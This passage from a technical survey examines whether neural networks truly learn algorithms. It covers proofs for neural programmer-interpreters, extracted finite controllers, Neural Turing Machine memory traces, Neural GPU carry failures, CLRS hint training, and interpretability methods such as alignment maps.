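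One list can be enough because of the interface. The original bubble sort interface passed the digits to the core, which made V too large to handle easily. For the proof, Cai and colleagues replaced the digits with the result of comparing them. A single sort of ten numbers then produces every sequence that can occur within a call. They also simplified their quick sort program, because an earlier version that worked equally well in tests was too complicated to verify.

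### What the proof takes for granted

The argument depends on the list of sequences in V being complete. The researchers worked out this list by reasoning about the scripted algorithm, and they could have missed one. The argument also requires the surrounding software to move the pointers and manage the stack correctly, and the network's arithmetic to always give the same result for the same inputs. The addition set assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues point out that a larger set could remove these restrictions.

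An interface that shows images is a more serious obstacle. If the core received handwritten digits, there could be too many possible inputs to test, or infinitely many.

Researchers also have to repeat the check for every new program, even though one core can run many. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) therefore limits the core to four templates that programs fill in: a sequence, a choice between two branches, and two kinds of recursion. One sweep of bubble sort, for instance, is a recursion that compares a pair, moves the pointers right and repeats until the end of the list. A separate network, called a detector, sends the core a single zero or one to indicate whether it has reached the end. Researchers can then check the core without considering any particular detector, but the full program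 is correct only if its detectors are too.

### Extracting a finite controller from the network

Recursive traces help the learner a lot by marking where every call begins and ends. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) removed those marks in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Their learned policy, called a controller, works on an unlimited grid. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves or stops. The training traces record only what the teacher read, wrote and did next, not its internal state.

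The main controller updates its hidden state by the rule hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the symbol it reads and A[xₜ] is a table of trained numbers for that symbol. Two similar tables turn hₜ₋₁ into scores for each symbol it could write and each move it could make, and the controller chooses the highest-scoring symbol and move.

Some controllers learned binary addition from 25 traces on numbers of up to three digits and then added 5,000-digit numbers. For decimal addition, 250 traces were enough. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful decimal controllers matched the reference trace at every step. But success depended on the training settings and the test. All nine settings for binary addition produced a controller that passed on random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five of these also passed on numbers that repeat a single digit.

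A match on every short input does not prove that a controller runs the teacher's algorithm. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller with 14 internal states that matches the 11-state teacher on every binary sum whose first number has at most three digits. If the first number has a fourth digit, this controller stops there. On 1111 + 1, both controllers write 1 at the fourth step, but the teacher moves right and the constructed one halts. The researchers also proved that no general procedure can calculate, for any two controllers of this kind, an input length up to which testing would be enough. Such a procedure could decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which is known to be impossible.

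The researchers therefore extracted a finite controller from each trained network and reasoned about its rules directly. The idea is an old one. As *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts, Giles and colleagues grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks into the states of a simple machine in 1991. (Some graph networks have discrete states from the start and need no such grouping.)

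Papazov and colleagues extracted controllers in two ways. In the first, they ran the network on sample inputs, recorded its hidden states and linked any two that lay within a distance ε of each other. Each linked group became one state of the new controller. If two members of a group led to different actions, they halved ε and started again. In the second, they used a version of the network whose tables contain probabilities. They trained it further to push each set of probabilities towards certainty on one choice, then kept only the most likely choice in each set.

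Eight proofs each show that an extracted controller behaves exactly like its teacher. Five cover controllers from the grouping method, for addition and multiplication in both binary and decimal, and for a universal interpreter, which reads a description of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) and carries out its steps. The other three cover controllers from the probability method, for binary addition, binary multiplication and the interpreter. The arithmetic proofs cover numbers of any length, including pairs of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. The interpreter proofs cover every binary Turing machine on every non-empty binary input.

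A learned controller can have a different number of states from its teacher. The grouping method's controller for binary addition has 22, twice as many as its teacher. The proof divides a run into 27 phases, such as "seek the plus sign" and "propagate a carry", and lists the states that the learned controller and the teacher can be in during each phase. Fifty checks then establish that, in every case that can arise, both write the same symbol, make the same move and enter the same next phase. Induction extends the match to runs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, generated the proofs. The researchers checked the arguments, and a program checked the individual transitions.

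These results apply to the trained network only under a further assumption. For the grouping method, the assumption is that no further run of the network would change the extracted controller. The evidence for this is stronger for binary addition, where the controller stopped changing at the fourth of 100 sample runs, than for decimal multiplication, where it kept changing until run 1,870 of 2,000. For the probability method, the assumption is that the hidden state always stays close enough to a single definite state for the correct action to keep the highest score, even after rounding errors.

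The recursive NPI did not need such an assumption, because its hidden state returns to zero at every call and the researchers could test the network itself on every sequence. The hidden state in Papazov and colleagues' networks never resets during a run, so it could in principle drift after millions of steps.

### When most steps are right

Few learned systems come with a proof. For the rest, researchers often report *step accuracy*, the share of correct next steps when every test state comes from the reference trace. In a rollout, the system instead continues from the states it produced itself, including any that are wrong.

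If a system is right with probability p at each step, and its errors are independent, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). At 99 per cent step accuracy, half of all runs have gone wrong after 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, half have gone wrong after 693. To have an even chance of completing the 50-million-step addition, a system with random errors could make only about one error in every 72 million steps.

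In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) measured both quantities on six algorithms for graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. He adapted two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to each algorithm separately. At each step, the model received a written description of the graph and the current state, and replied with one action, which ordinary software carried out. The 150 test graphs had 20 to 30 points each, and a run took about 25 steps. Without adaptation, neither model completed any run correctly.

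The table gives the results for the adapted Llama model. The third column is pᵗ, where p is the step accuracy and t is the average length of a run.

| Algorithm | Step accuracy | Expected success if errors are independent | Rollouts with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97% | 97% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96% | 96% |
| Greedy colouring | 98.8% | 73% | 80% |
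| Prim (cheapest connecting links) | 93.9% | 21% | 41% |
| Borůvka (cheapest connecting links) | 92.7% | 16% | 21% |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 83.5% | 1% | 13% |

So a model that is right at 93 steps out of 100 can fail four runs out of five, and the compounding of per-step errors is enough to explain this. The rollouts did about as well as the formula predicts or better, so these figures are no evidence that the models coped especially badly with states produced by their own errors. Podstawski also warns against interpreting the gap between per-step accuracy and whole-run success that way.

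The formula can also be badly wrong. From Qwen's step accuracy of 97.0 per cent on breadth-first search, it predicts that 46 per cent of rollouts would succeed, but 95 per cent did. Qwen's errors were concentrated in a few difficult graphs. It made about 115 wrong choices on reference states, but only seven rollouts failed. If nearly all of the wrong choices were on those seven graphs, each graph had about 16.

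Even where the formula comes close, its assumptions may not hold. For Llama on Borůvka's algorithm, a constant error rate would put the first mistake of a failed run at about step 9 on average. Podstawski found an average of step 20.7, so the errors came mostly near the end. Detecting this requires a record of how long each rollout matched the reference trace, since neither the step accuracy nor the success rate shows it.

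Some of the runs counted as failures may also have found an optimal answer. The links had whole-number weights from 1 to 10, so ties were common, and two different sets of links can have the same total weight. Podstawski counted only the set chosen by his reference program as correct. His looser test checked only that the chosen links connected all the points without a loop, not that their total weight was the lowest possible. Llama passed it in 55 per cent of its Borůvka runs, so the share of optimal answers lies between 21 and 55 per cent.

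Podstawski's models received only the current state at each step. A language model that also receives its earlier answers can do worse after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this by asking models to keep a running total over many turns and inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though each answer was judged only on whether it updated the previous total correctly. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect.

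Removing the history avoids this problem, much as recursive calls stop NPI from passing its hidden state from one column to the next. But the history can also help a system detect mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models need long tasks broken into parts to remain stable, and proposes looking a few steps ahead and comparing overlapping predictions, so that the model keeps enough context to correct errors. A recursive call to ADD has no such safeguard, so if an earlier call wrote the wrong carry, the next one adds it.

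## Memory accesses of the Neural Turing Machine

When a network is trained on a teacher's traces, the obvious algorithm to look for is the teacher's. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) trained their networks only on inputs and correct outputs, without traces. They then tried to work out the algorithm each network had learned from where it wrote to and read from its memory.

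### A controller with a memory

In a Neural Turing Machine, a network called the controller receives the input and produces the output. It can also use a separate memory, which in these experiments was a table of 128 locations with 20 numbers in each. An ordinary computer reads one location at a time, but the controller reads all of them at once in different proportions. Its read weighting gives each location i a share w(i), and the shares add up to 1. The read returns the weighted average Σ w(i)M(i), where M(i) is the row of numbers at location i. The controller uses a similar write weighting to partly erase each row and add new numbers to it, in proportion to that row's share.

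Spreading each access across memory locations makes training possible. Training adjusts the network in small steps, and a slight change in the weighting changes the output only slightly, whereas a jump from one location to another would change it abruptly.

The controller can set a weighting by content or by location. To search by content, it issues a key of 20 numbers, and the weighting favours the locations whose contents are most similar to the key. To move by location, it shifts its previous weighting, usually by one place. Each shift slightly blurs the weighting, so repeated shifts would spread a sharp focus over several locations. A last step counteracts this by raising every weight to a power and rescaling them to add up to 1.

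The weightings recorded over a run form the execution trace. How much of the method they reveal depends partly on the controller, and Graves and colleagues tried two kinds. A recurrent controller has a hidden state, so it can also store information outside the memory. A feedforward controller has no hidden state and must write everything it will need later to the memory, which usually makes its method easier to follow.

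### Copying a sequence

In the copy task, the network received up to 20 rows of eight random bits, followed by an end marker, and then had to reproduce the rows with no further input. Graves and colleagues displayed the memory accesses for one test run. At each step, the weighting was sharply focused on a single location, and at the next step it had moved one place along. The network read from exactly the locations it had written to, in the same order, and the rows it read matched those it had added. They summarised the method in pseudocode, an informal program, which amounts to this:

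1. Go to a start location.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input row at the current location and move one place along.
3. Return to the start location.
4. Read the row at the current location, output it, move one place along, and repeat.

The return to the start is a search by content, and the other moves are shifts by location.

The controller's reads retraced its writes, which is good evidence that the network used its memory as a list. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the controller had stored the sequence in some other way. An experimenter could strengthen the case by swapping the rows at two memory locations after the end marker. If the network follows the pseudocode, it should then output those two rows in swapped positions. Graves and colleagues did not report such a test.

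The network copied sequences of 30 and 50 rows with few mistakes, while a standard recurrent network without the memory deteriorated quickly beyond 20. But with 120 rows, the Neural Turing Machine output one row twice, and every later row came out one place late. Following the pseudocode would not produce this error, and the memory had not run out, since 120 rows fit into 128 locations. The read weighting may have failed to move at one step, or an earlier write may have left the same row in two locations. The memory accesses from that run could show which happened. Either way, "move one place along" idealises a shift that the network computes afresh each time and can get wrong.

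### A loop that doesn't know when to stop

The repeat-copy task added a number to the input. The network had to output the sequence that many times and then emit an end marker. During training, both the sequence length and the number of repeats ranged from one to ten.

In a run with six repeats, the network's memory accesses would look to a programmer like a loop with a counter. The network wrote the sequence once and read through it six times. Between passes, the read weighting seemed to shift to an extra location, which Graves and colleagues compared to a "goto" statement, an instruction that sends a program to an earlier line.

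The loop worked well on sequences twice as long as those in training. With twice as many repeats instead, the network still copied fairly accurately but emitted an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. It had not learned to count repeats in general. Graves and colleagues suggested that this was because the input gave the number of repeats as a single scaled value, which doesn't extend easily beyond the trained range.

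The memory accesses show that the network runs a loop, but they don't show what makes the loop end. A loop with a true counter and a loop that recognises only the numbers up to ten would look the same in every run with ten repeats or fewer.

### Looking up an item by a key

For associative recall, the network received a list of two to six items, each made of three rows of six bits, with a marker between items. It then received one of the items again and had to output the item that came after it. One obvious method is to compare the repeated item with each stored item in turn.

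The trace pointed to something else. After the query, the network jumped straight to the correct item and read its three rows from neighbouring locations. Graves and colleagues found the explanation in the writes. The network had written to memory even when the input was only a marker, and it had written something different each time. They also compared the key it used after the query with these extra rows, and found that it corresponded to the one written after the matching item. They concluded that the network did the following:

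- At each marker, it stored a compressed version of the item just received.
- After the query, it computed the same compressed version again, searched the memory for it by content, and moved one place along to the next item.

To establish this, the researchers needed the contents of the writes and the key as well as the locations. They analyzed a single run of a network with a recurrent controller, but the version that did best on long lists, with almost no errors at 12 items, had a feedforward controller. That controller has no hidden state in which to collect three rows before compressing them, so it may have used a different method.

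In another task, the trace helped to explain an error. The network had to predict each bit in a sequence of 200, where the chance of a 1 depended on the previous five bits. The best method is to count the zeros (N₀) and ones (N₁) that have followed each five-bit pattern and predict a 1 with probability (N₁ + ½)/(N₀ + N₁ + 1). When a pattern recurred, the network read the same location as before and then wrote to it, much as a program would update a count. When it made one clear mistake, the last five bits were 01101, but it seems to have used the location for 01111. This suggests that its method was reasonable and that the error came from using the wrong location.

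### Sorting by priority

In the sorting task, the network received 20 rows of bits, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priority, sorted by priority. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would learn a heap sort. A heap is a tree in which each entry ranks above the two below it, and 16 entries suited a tree of depth four.

The memory accesses suggested that the network used each row's priority to decide where to write it, and they showed no heap sort. The network then read the locations in increasing order, which produced the sorted list. A person might sort numbered cards this way, by laying each one at roughly the right distance along a table and then picking them up from one end.

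The researchers tested the idea by fitting a linear function to the observed write locations:

location ≈ a + b × priority

Here a and b are the same for every row in the list. The fitted locations closely matched the observed ones.

Checking the writes against a linear function is a stronger use of a trace than inspection. Someone who looks at a picture of memory accesses can usually find a description that suits it, and it may be unclear what would have counted against that description. The linear function gives a location for every write, and with only two adjustable numbers and 20 writes, it could easily have failed to fit. The fit is also evidence against the alternative, a heap, which places each entry according to how it compares with other entries and keeps moving entries as the sort proceeds. A straight line based on each row's own priority would normally fit a heap's writes badly.

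The researchers fitted the function to the same writes it was meant to explain, and showed the agreement in a picture without giving an error rate. The test would be more convincing if they fixed a and b on some lists and predicted the writes on others, or changed one row's priority and checked that only that row's write location moved.

The linear function can't be the whole algorithm either. If the network wrote each row to a single location and spread the rows evenly over all 128, at least two of the 20 rows would fall on the same location by chance in about four lists out of five. The network must either have some way to keep such rows apart or make mistakes on them. The network's best feedforward version used eight read heads and eight write heads, which might help, but the fit doesn't show how. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018), a later reimplementation, tested copying, repeat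 copying and associative recall but not sorting.

### Long carries in the Neural GPU

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) replaced the separate memory with a grid. Their network, the Neural GPU, writes the whole input into the grid and then updates every cell from its near neighbours, using the same rule each time. It repeats the update as many times as there are symbols in the input. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best versions made no errors on addition or multiplication in any test, including tests on numbers of 2,000 bits.

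The Neural GPU has no individual reads and writes to log, because every cell in its grid changes at every step. Kaiser and Sutskever released a video of the grid in shades of grey, which shows fairly clearly that the network duplicates a sequence by moving part of it down the grid. They did not identify how it multiplies, so the evidence that it had learned an algorithm came mainly from tests on long inputs.

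In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) looked for inputs on which the Neural GPU fails. Their addition models correctly solved more than 99 per cent of random sums far longer than those in training, but often failed when a carry had to pass through many columns, as in 99999999 + 1. The schoolbook method applies the same rule in every column, so it works however long the carry is.

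Random tests rarely contain long carries. The chance of a carry passing through k given columns falls roughly as 2⁻ᵏ in binary and 10⁻ᵏ in decimal. For eight decimal columns that is one in 100 million, so about one in a million random 100-digit sums would contain a carry that long.

Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition model 1,121 times from different random starting points and measured how long a carry had to be before the error rate passed 50 per cent. That length was between seven and nine digits for 94 per cent of the models and at least 33 digits for another 5.5 per cent, with a maximum of 112. Adding long carries to the training examples did not solve the problem. Models trained on carries of 20 digits could usually handle those, but not carries of 30.

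Models failed at multiplication in stranger ways. A model with an error rate below 1 per cent on random 100-digit numbers could calculate 2 × 2, but got it wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Leading zeros add columns to the schoolbook method but don't make it more difficult.

These failures show that the networks' success on long random numbers did not establish that they used the schoolbook method. They don't show which method the networks used instead. The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Cai and colleagues' proofs likewise relied on a finite set of carefully chosen problems.

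### What replaced these networks

Neither architecture is in common use today. Each memory operation in a Neural Turing Machine depends on the one before, so training can't process a long sequence in parallel. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, give this as the main reason such designs are much less efficient than modern language-model architectures. These include transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel, and state-space models such as Mamba.

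Neural Turing Machines can still outperform newer designs on small problems. Faria and Candido Junior trained several architectures on six tasks, including binary addition and reversing a string, and tested them on inputs up to three times as long as those used in training. The best Neural Turing Machines scored 100 per cent on every task, while no small transformer exceeded 65 per cent on any. But only 35 per cent of the Neural Turing Machine runs were perfect, so a method inferred from one successful network may not apply to another.

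Transformers retain part of the design, using weightings called attention to combine information from different positions. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (2025), a review, lists the Neural Turing Machine among the early systems with content-based addressing. Newer models have adapted this method to search much larger stores.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, also automated much of the work of inferring a program. They built a transformer whose attention should settle on one position at a time. Over a whole validation set, they test whether each attention unit always looks back a fixed number of places or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They took this distinction between location and content from the Neural Turing Machine. A separate search finds formulas for the arithmetic, and the result is a Python program. When they removed the arithmetic units from a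 network that found the larger of two numbers and retrained it, the new network gave the same answers but used attention to select the larger number.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers of a standard design into programs, which can run to millions of lines, and then deletes every part whose removal barely changes the output. This cut one program, which finds the most frequent character in a string, from 16,201,616 lines to three.

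Unlike the Neural Turing Machine, the programs extracted from the transformer copy and sort without stepping through a list of stored locations. To copy a string with no repeated symbols, the transformer searches the original string for the symbol it has just written and outputs the one after it. To sort, it repeatedly picks the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote.

Huang and colleagues tried to extract programs from transformers trained on algorithmic tasks such as copying and sorting. They succeeded for all eight tasks on which the transformer also worked on longer inputs, but for none of the three on which it didn't. They count an extraction as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. A program can pass this test and still differ from the network on rare inputs, such as sums with long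 carries, which random sampling almost never produces.

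## Graph networks trained to imitate insertion sort and path-finding

A graph network stores a row of numbers for each node of a graph and updates every row at every step, so an investigator has to decode those rows to follow the network's method. Researchers have often trained these networks on the scripted algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, as well as its answers, hoping that the networks would also learn its steps.

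### Hints from thirty textbook algorithms

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses 30 algorithms from a standard textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose initials give the benchmark its name. For each algorithm, a program generates random inputs, runs the algorithm on them, and stores each input with its final output and the hints for each step.

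In the sorting tasks, each number in the list is a point in the graph. The network does not rearrange the numbers. It gives each one a pointer to the number that comes before it, and the first number points to itself. The hints for insertion sort include these pointers at every stage. For the list [5,2,4,3,1], they change as follows:

| Stage | List | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to |
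|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [5,2,4,3,1] | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Insert 2 | [2,5,4,3,1] | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Insert 4 | [2,4,5,3,1] | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Insert 3 | [2,3,4,5,1] | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Insert 1 | [1,2,3,4,5] | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Veličković and colleagues recorded one step of insertion sort for each inserted number and left out the swaps in between, because a graph network can compare a number with all the others at once. A list of 16 numbers takes 15 steps.

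At each step, encoders turn the input and the current hints into rows of numbers. A processor then sends a message from every point to every other point. In the most common version, each point takes the largest value at each position across the messages it receives and uses the result to update its own row. Decoders then predict the next hints, which become input to the following step. After the last step, a separate answer decoder produces the final pointers. During training, but not in rollouts, the researchers replaced the predicted hints with the correct ones half the time.

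Training minimises the sum of two kinds of error:

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

The first term measures the error in the final answer, and the second adds up the errors in the hints. Because the two terms are added, training can lower the total by reducing only the first.

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental because a small set of inputs and outputs may fit more than one algorithm. They also warned that networks trained on hints usually predict them imperfectly and depart subtly from the algorithm. Their message-passing network, the version described above, scored 96.7 per cent on insertion sort at the training length of 16, but 19.8 per cent at length 64. The best of the other designs scored 71.4 per cent at the longer length.

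In the sorted list, each number points to the largest number smaller than itself. A network in which every node receives a message from every other could in principle take a shortcut and find that number in one step, without inserting anything.

### Reading the answer after every step

One way to look for shortcuts is to apply the answer decoder after every step, not just the last. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) does this with recurrent networks that pass their data through the same block of layers many times. One task was to compute running parities, where each output bit is 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones up to that position. For the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the output is 1, 1, 1, 0.

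The researchers trained a network on 32-bit strings with ten passes through the block, then ran it on a 40-bit string and showed its output after each of 11 passes. The early bits settled first, and the last ones settled only on the final pass. The researchers found this remarkably similar to a naive script that reads the string from left to right and keeps a running total.

The network's wiring accounts for part of the resemblance. Each layer combines a position only with its immediate neighbours, so the block's four layers move information at most four places per pass, and four layers outside the block add up to four more places in total. After t passes, the network can have computed at most the first 4t + 5 bits, because the first input bit has not yet reached the later positions. A 40-bit string therefore needs at least nine passes, whatever method the network uses.

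The order in which the bits settle is also weak evidence that the network follows the naive script rather than a parallel method. Schwarzschild and colleagues noted that programmers usually compute such sums with reduction trees, which combine partial totals in parallel. One common parallel method also settles the early bits first, but the settled stretch doubles in length each round, whereas the naive script adds one bit at a time. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to measure how fast the settled stretch grows in a network whose wiring allows it to double.

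The researchers also trained networks on small mazes and tested them on larger ones. In one example, the decoded output after four passes showed two routes leading from the start. By the seventh pass it showed only the correct path, but at the ninth a few squares flipped and the answer was wrong again. Unlike a scripted search, which would have stopped when it found the path, the network had no stopping rule, so the researchers used the output from the pass with the highest confidence.

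### Lists that decode as sorted too early

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) applied the same diagnostic to the official CLRS baseline and got the opposite result. They gave the trained network 64 lists of 16 numbers. The answer decoder already produced a fully sorted list for 5 of them at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10.

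Of the 64 reference traces, 5 finished at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15. This is about what one would expect from random lists, since one in 16 has its largest number last and needs no fifteenth insertion. The network had half the lists in order by step 4, so it could not have held only insertion sort's current state.

Being able to decode the final order early does not by itself rule out insertion sort, because the network could also be keeping an accurate record of the partly sorted list. But accuracy on a representative hint was low throughout the run, and during training the output error fell quickly while the hint error barely changed. Together, these results are good evidence that the network did not follow the trace it was trained to imitate.

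They do not show what the network did instead. Mylonas and Spyropoulos cautioned that an early decode does not identify the sorting method, and that they had applied the decoder at steps where the network does not normally use it. The decoder may do some of the sorting, but it can't do all of it. The same decoder succeeded on 5 lists at step 2 and 32 at step 4, so the processor must have made progress in between.

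Their plot of the two errors covers only 1,000 training updates, while Veličković and colleagues trained for 10,000. The hint error might have fallen in a longer run, so the early decoding is worth repeating at several stages of training. An experimenter could also replace the hints at step 5 with those from a different list. If the answer stayed the same, the network would not be relying on the hints at that step.

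### Insertion sort with six states

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that could not carry a hidden plan from one step to the next. They adapted an approach from Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), in which every point must be in one of a few permitted states after each step.

The network arranges the list as a chain, so each point exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Each point holds a number to be sorted and one of six states. The states mark, for example, the number being inserted, the number to its left, and the number to insert next. The network also receives the result of every comparison between neighbours. It must learn when two neighbours should swap numbers and how the states should change.

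Deciding when to insert the next number requires information from further away, because the current insertion must finish first and may do so at the far end of the chain. The researchers therefore added a virtual node, an extra point that receives a summary of all the links and sends it to every point in the list.

The network trained only on lists of 16 numbers and received the correct state at each step. In rollouts on lists of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, it sorted every list, and every state matched the reference trace. This trace was more detailed than the one in CLRS because it recorded each comparison and swap within an insertion.

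The match is also better evidence than a successful decoding would be, because only the states and the numbers being sorted pass from one step to the next. If the network were using a different algorithm, any information it needed to keep between steps would have to be stored in those same states and numbers.

To achieve this, the researchers had to build much of insertion sort into the network's design and training. Even with the chain, the six states and the comparisons supplied, the network sorted no lists, not even lists of 16, until they added a training signal for the virtual node that indicated at each step whether the current insertion had finished. The network already had enough information to compute this, but it did not learn to do so from training on the states and numbers alone. The experiment shows that a network can learn to execute insertion sort when most of the algorithm's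 structure is built in, but it provides no evidence that a less restricted network would discover the algorithm.

Perfect scores at length 128 do not guarantee perfect scores at every length. The virtual node takes a weighted average over all the links, and no link has a weight of exactly zero, so as the list grows, the many idle links could outweigh the two that matter. A proof like the one Cai and colleagues gave for recursive programs would have to rule this out.

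### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers could compare trained networks directly with a faithful one if they could see what a faithful network looks like inside. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) built faithful networks by *neural compilation*, which calculates a network's weights from a program instead of training them. They used graph attention networks, in which each point takes a weighted average of information from its neighbours.

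They compiled two algorithms. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting point, visiting all of that point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Bellman-Ford finds the shortest distances from a starting point when the links have different lengths. At each step, every point v updates its estimated distance by the rule

d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [d(u) + w(u,v)],

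where w(u,v) is the length of the link between them. In the compiled Bellman-Ford network, each point needs only four numbers: its distance so far, whether the search has reached it, the previous point on its path, and its own label. The smallest version of the network has about 500 weights.

Saldyt and Kambhampati also trained ordinary networks on these algorithms and on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backtracking. These are the average scores on graphs larger than those used in training:

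| Algorithm | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

The traces did not improve any of the three averages. The gaps for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford may be smaller than they look, because the averages with traces include runs under slightly different settings. But *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reported a similar pattern across CLRS, with hints lowering the scores on most algorithms for each of three processors.

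Networks trained on traces predicted the hints well only early in a run, even for breadth-first search, where their final answers were nearly always right. The researchers also compared the trained networks' attention weights with those the algorithm would require. The two were slightly similar at first and then diverged. Across many trained networks, neither measure of faithfulness was strongly related to accuracy, so high accuracy was weak evidence that a network followed the algorithm.

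The design of the network may explain some of the mismatch for Bellman-Ford. In a standard graph attention network, the link lengths affect how heavily the information from each neighbour is weighted, but they are not part of that information, so there is no obvious place to add up distances along a path. The decoders do receive the link lengths, and Saldyt and Kambhampati found that a surprising amount of computation happens in the decoders. When they let the processor use the lengths directly, the average score rose from 86.6 to 90.7 per cent, though the best score hardly changed.

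A network may have the states that the hints describe even if it fails to predict those hints. The network that scored nearly 100 per cent on breadth-first search presumably kept some record of which points it had reached, and Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledged that the decoding could be at fault. A compiled network is also only one way to implement an algorithm. A trained network could arrange the same variables differently and use other attention weights, just as two valid traces can order their steps differently.

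Training did not reliably preserve the compiled solutions either. When the researchers continued training from the compiled weights, the average score fell to roughly 80 per cent, with large differences between runs. They attributed this partly to the compiled weights being sparse, with a few numbers holding all the important information.

The length of its traces does not explain why depth-first search was hard to learn. When the researchers lengthened the traces of breadth-first search by recording one neighbour at a time, networks still scored 92.9 per cent. Simplifying the traces of depth-first search did not help. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that networks most easily learn algorithms whose steps can run in parallel, as those of breadth-first search can.

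### A flexible map can find almost any algorithm

A decoder that is too simple can miss a state that the network holds, while one that is too powerful can calculate the state instead of reading it from the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the second problem is serious even for a method that uses interventions.

The method tests whether a network implements an algorithm with some intermediate variable V. It relies on an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the network's hidden numbers into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold V. The test goes as follows:

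1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and convert both hidden states with the map.
2. In the base run, replace the coordinates for V with those from the source run.
3. Convert the result back into hidden numbers and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the outputs agree. Researchers usually train the map to maximize this share, then measure it on new examples.

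Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every possible output can be reached from each layer. The hidden state then identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can do the algorithm's computation itself, by computing V for that input and, after the replacement, returning a hidden state that leads to the required output.

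Such maps have also been trained in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task at all, so they could hardly have been using the algorithm.

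Two results were warning signs. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden numbers, were close to perfectly accurate only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. The flexible map had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. An investigator can therefore learn a lot by trying the same map on an untrained network and on unfamiliar inputs.

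The early decoding of insertion sort is less exposed to this problem because Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the sorted lists at step 4 by reusing the decoder that the network had learned for its final answers. A powerful new decoder, trained separately on each step, might have sorted the lists itself from the input values alone.

### Simple maps

Allowing only linear maps should make a match depend more on the network, because a linear map can't carry out much of an algorithm itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists commonly use linear maps to compare brains with computer models, though they disagree about whether such maps are too permissive or too restrictive. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. The same paper reports no known case of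 a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

Researchers who train decoders to read hidden states have faced this choice for years. Sutter and colleagues list several of their remedies, such as checking how much a decoder can memorise, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. None of these determines the right level of complexity, and Sutter and colleagues concluded that researchers have to decide case by case.

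Even linear maps can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose another hidden number records the subject's gender, but nothing later in the network uses it. A linear map can combine this number with the one that controls the verb and make it look as though gender determines the verb.

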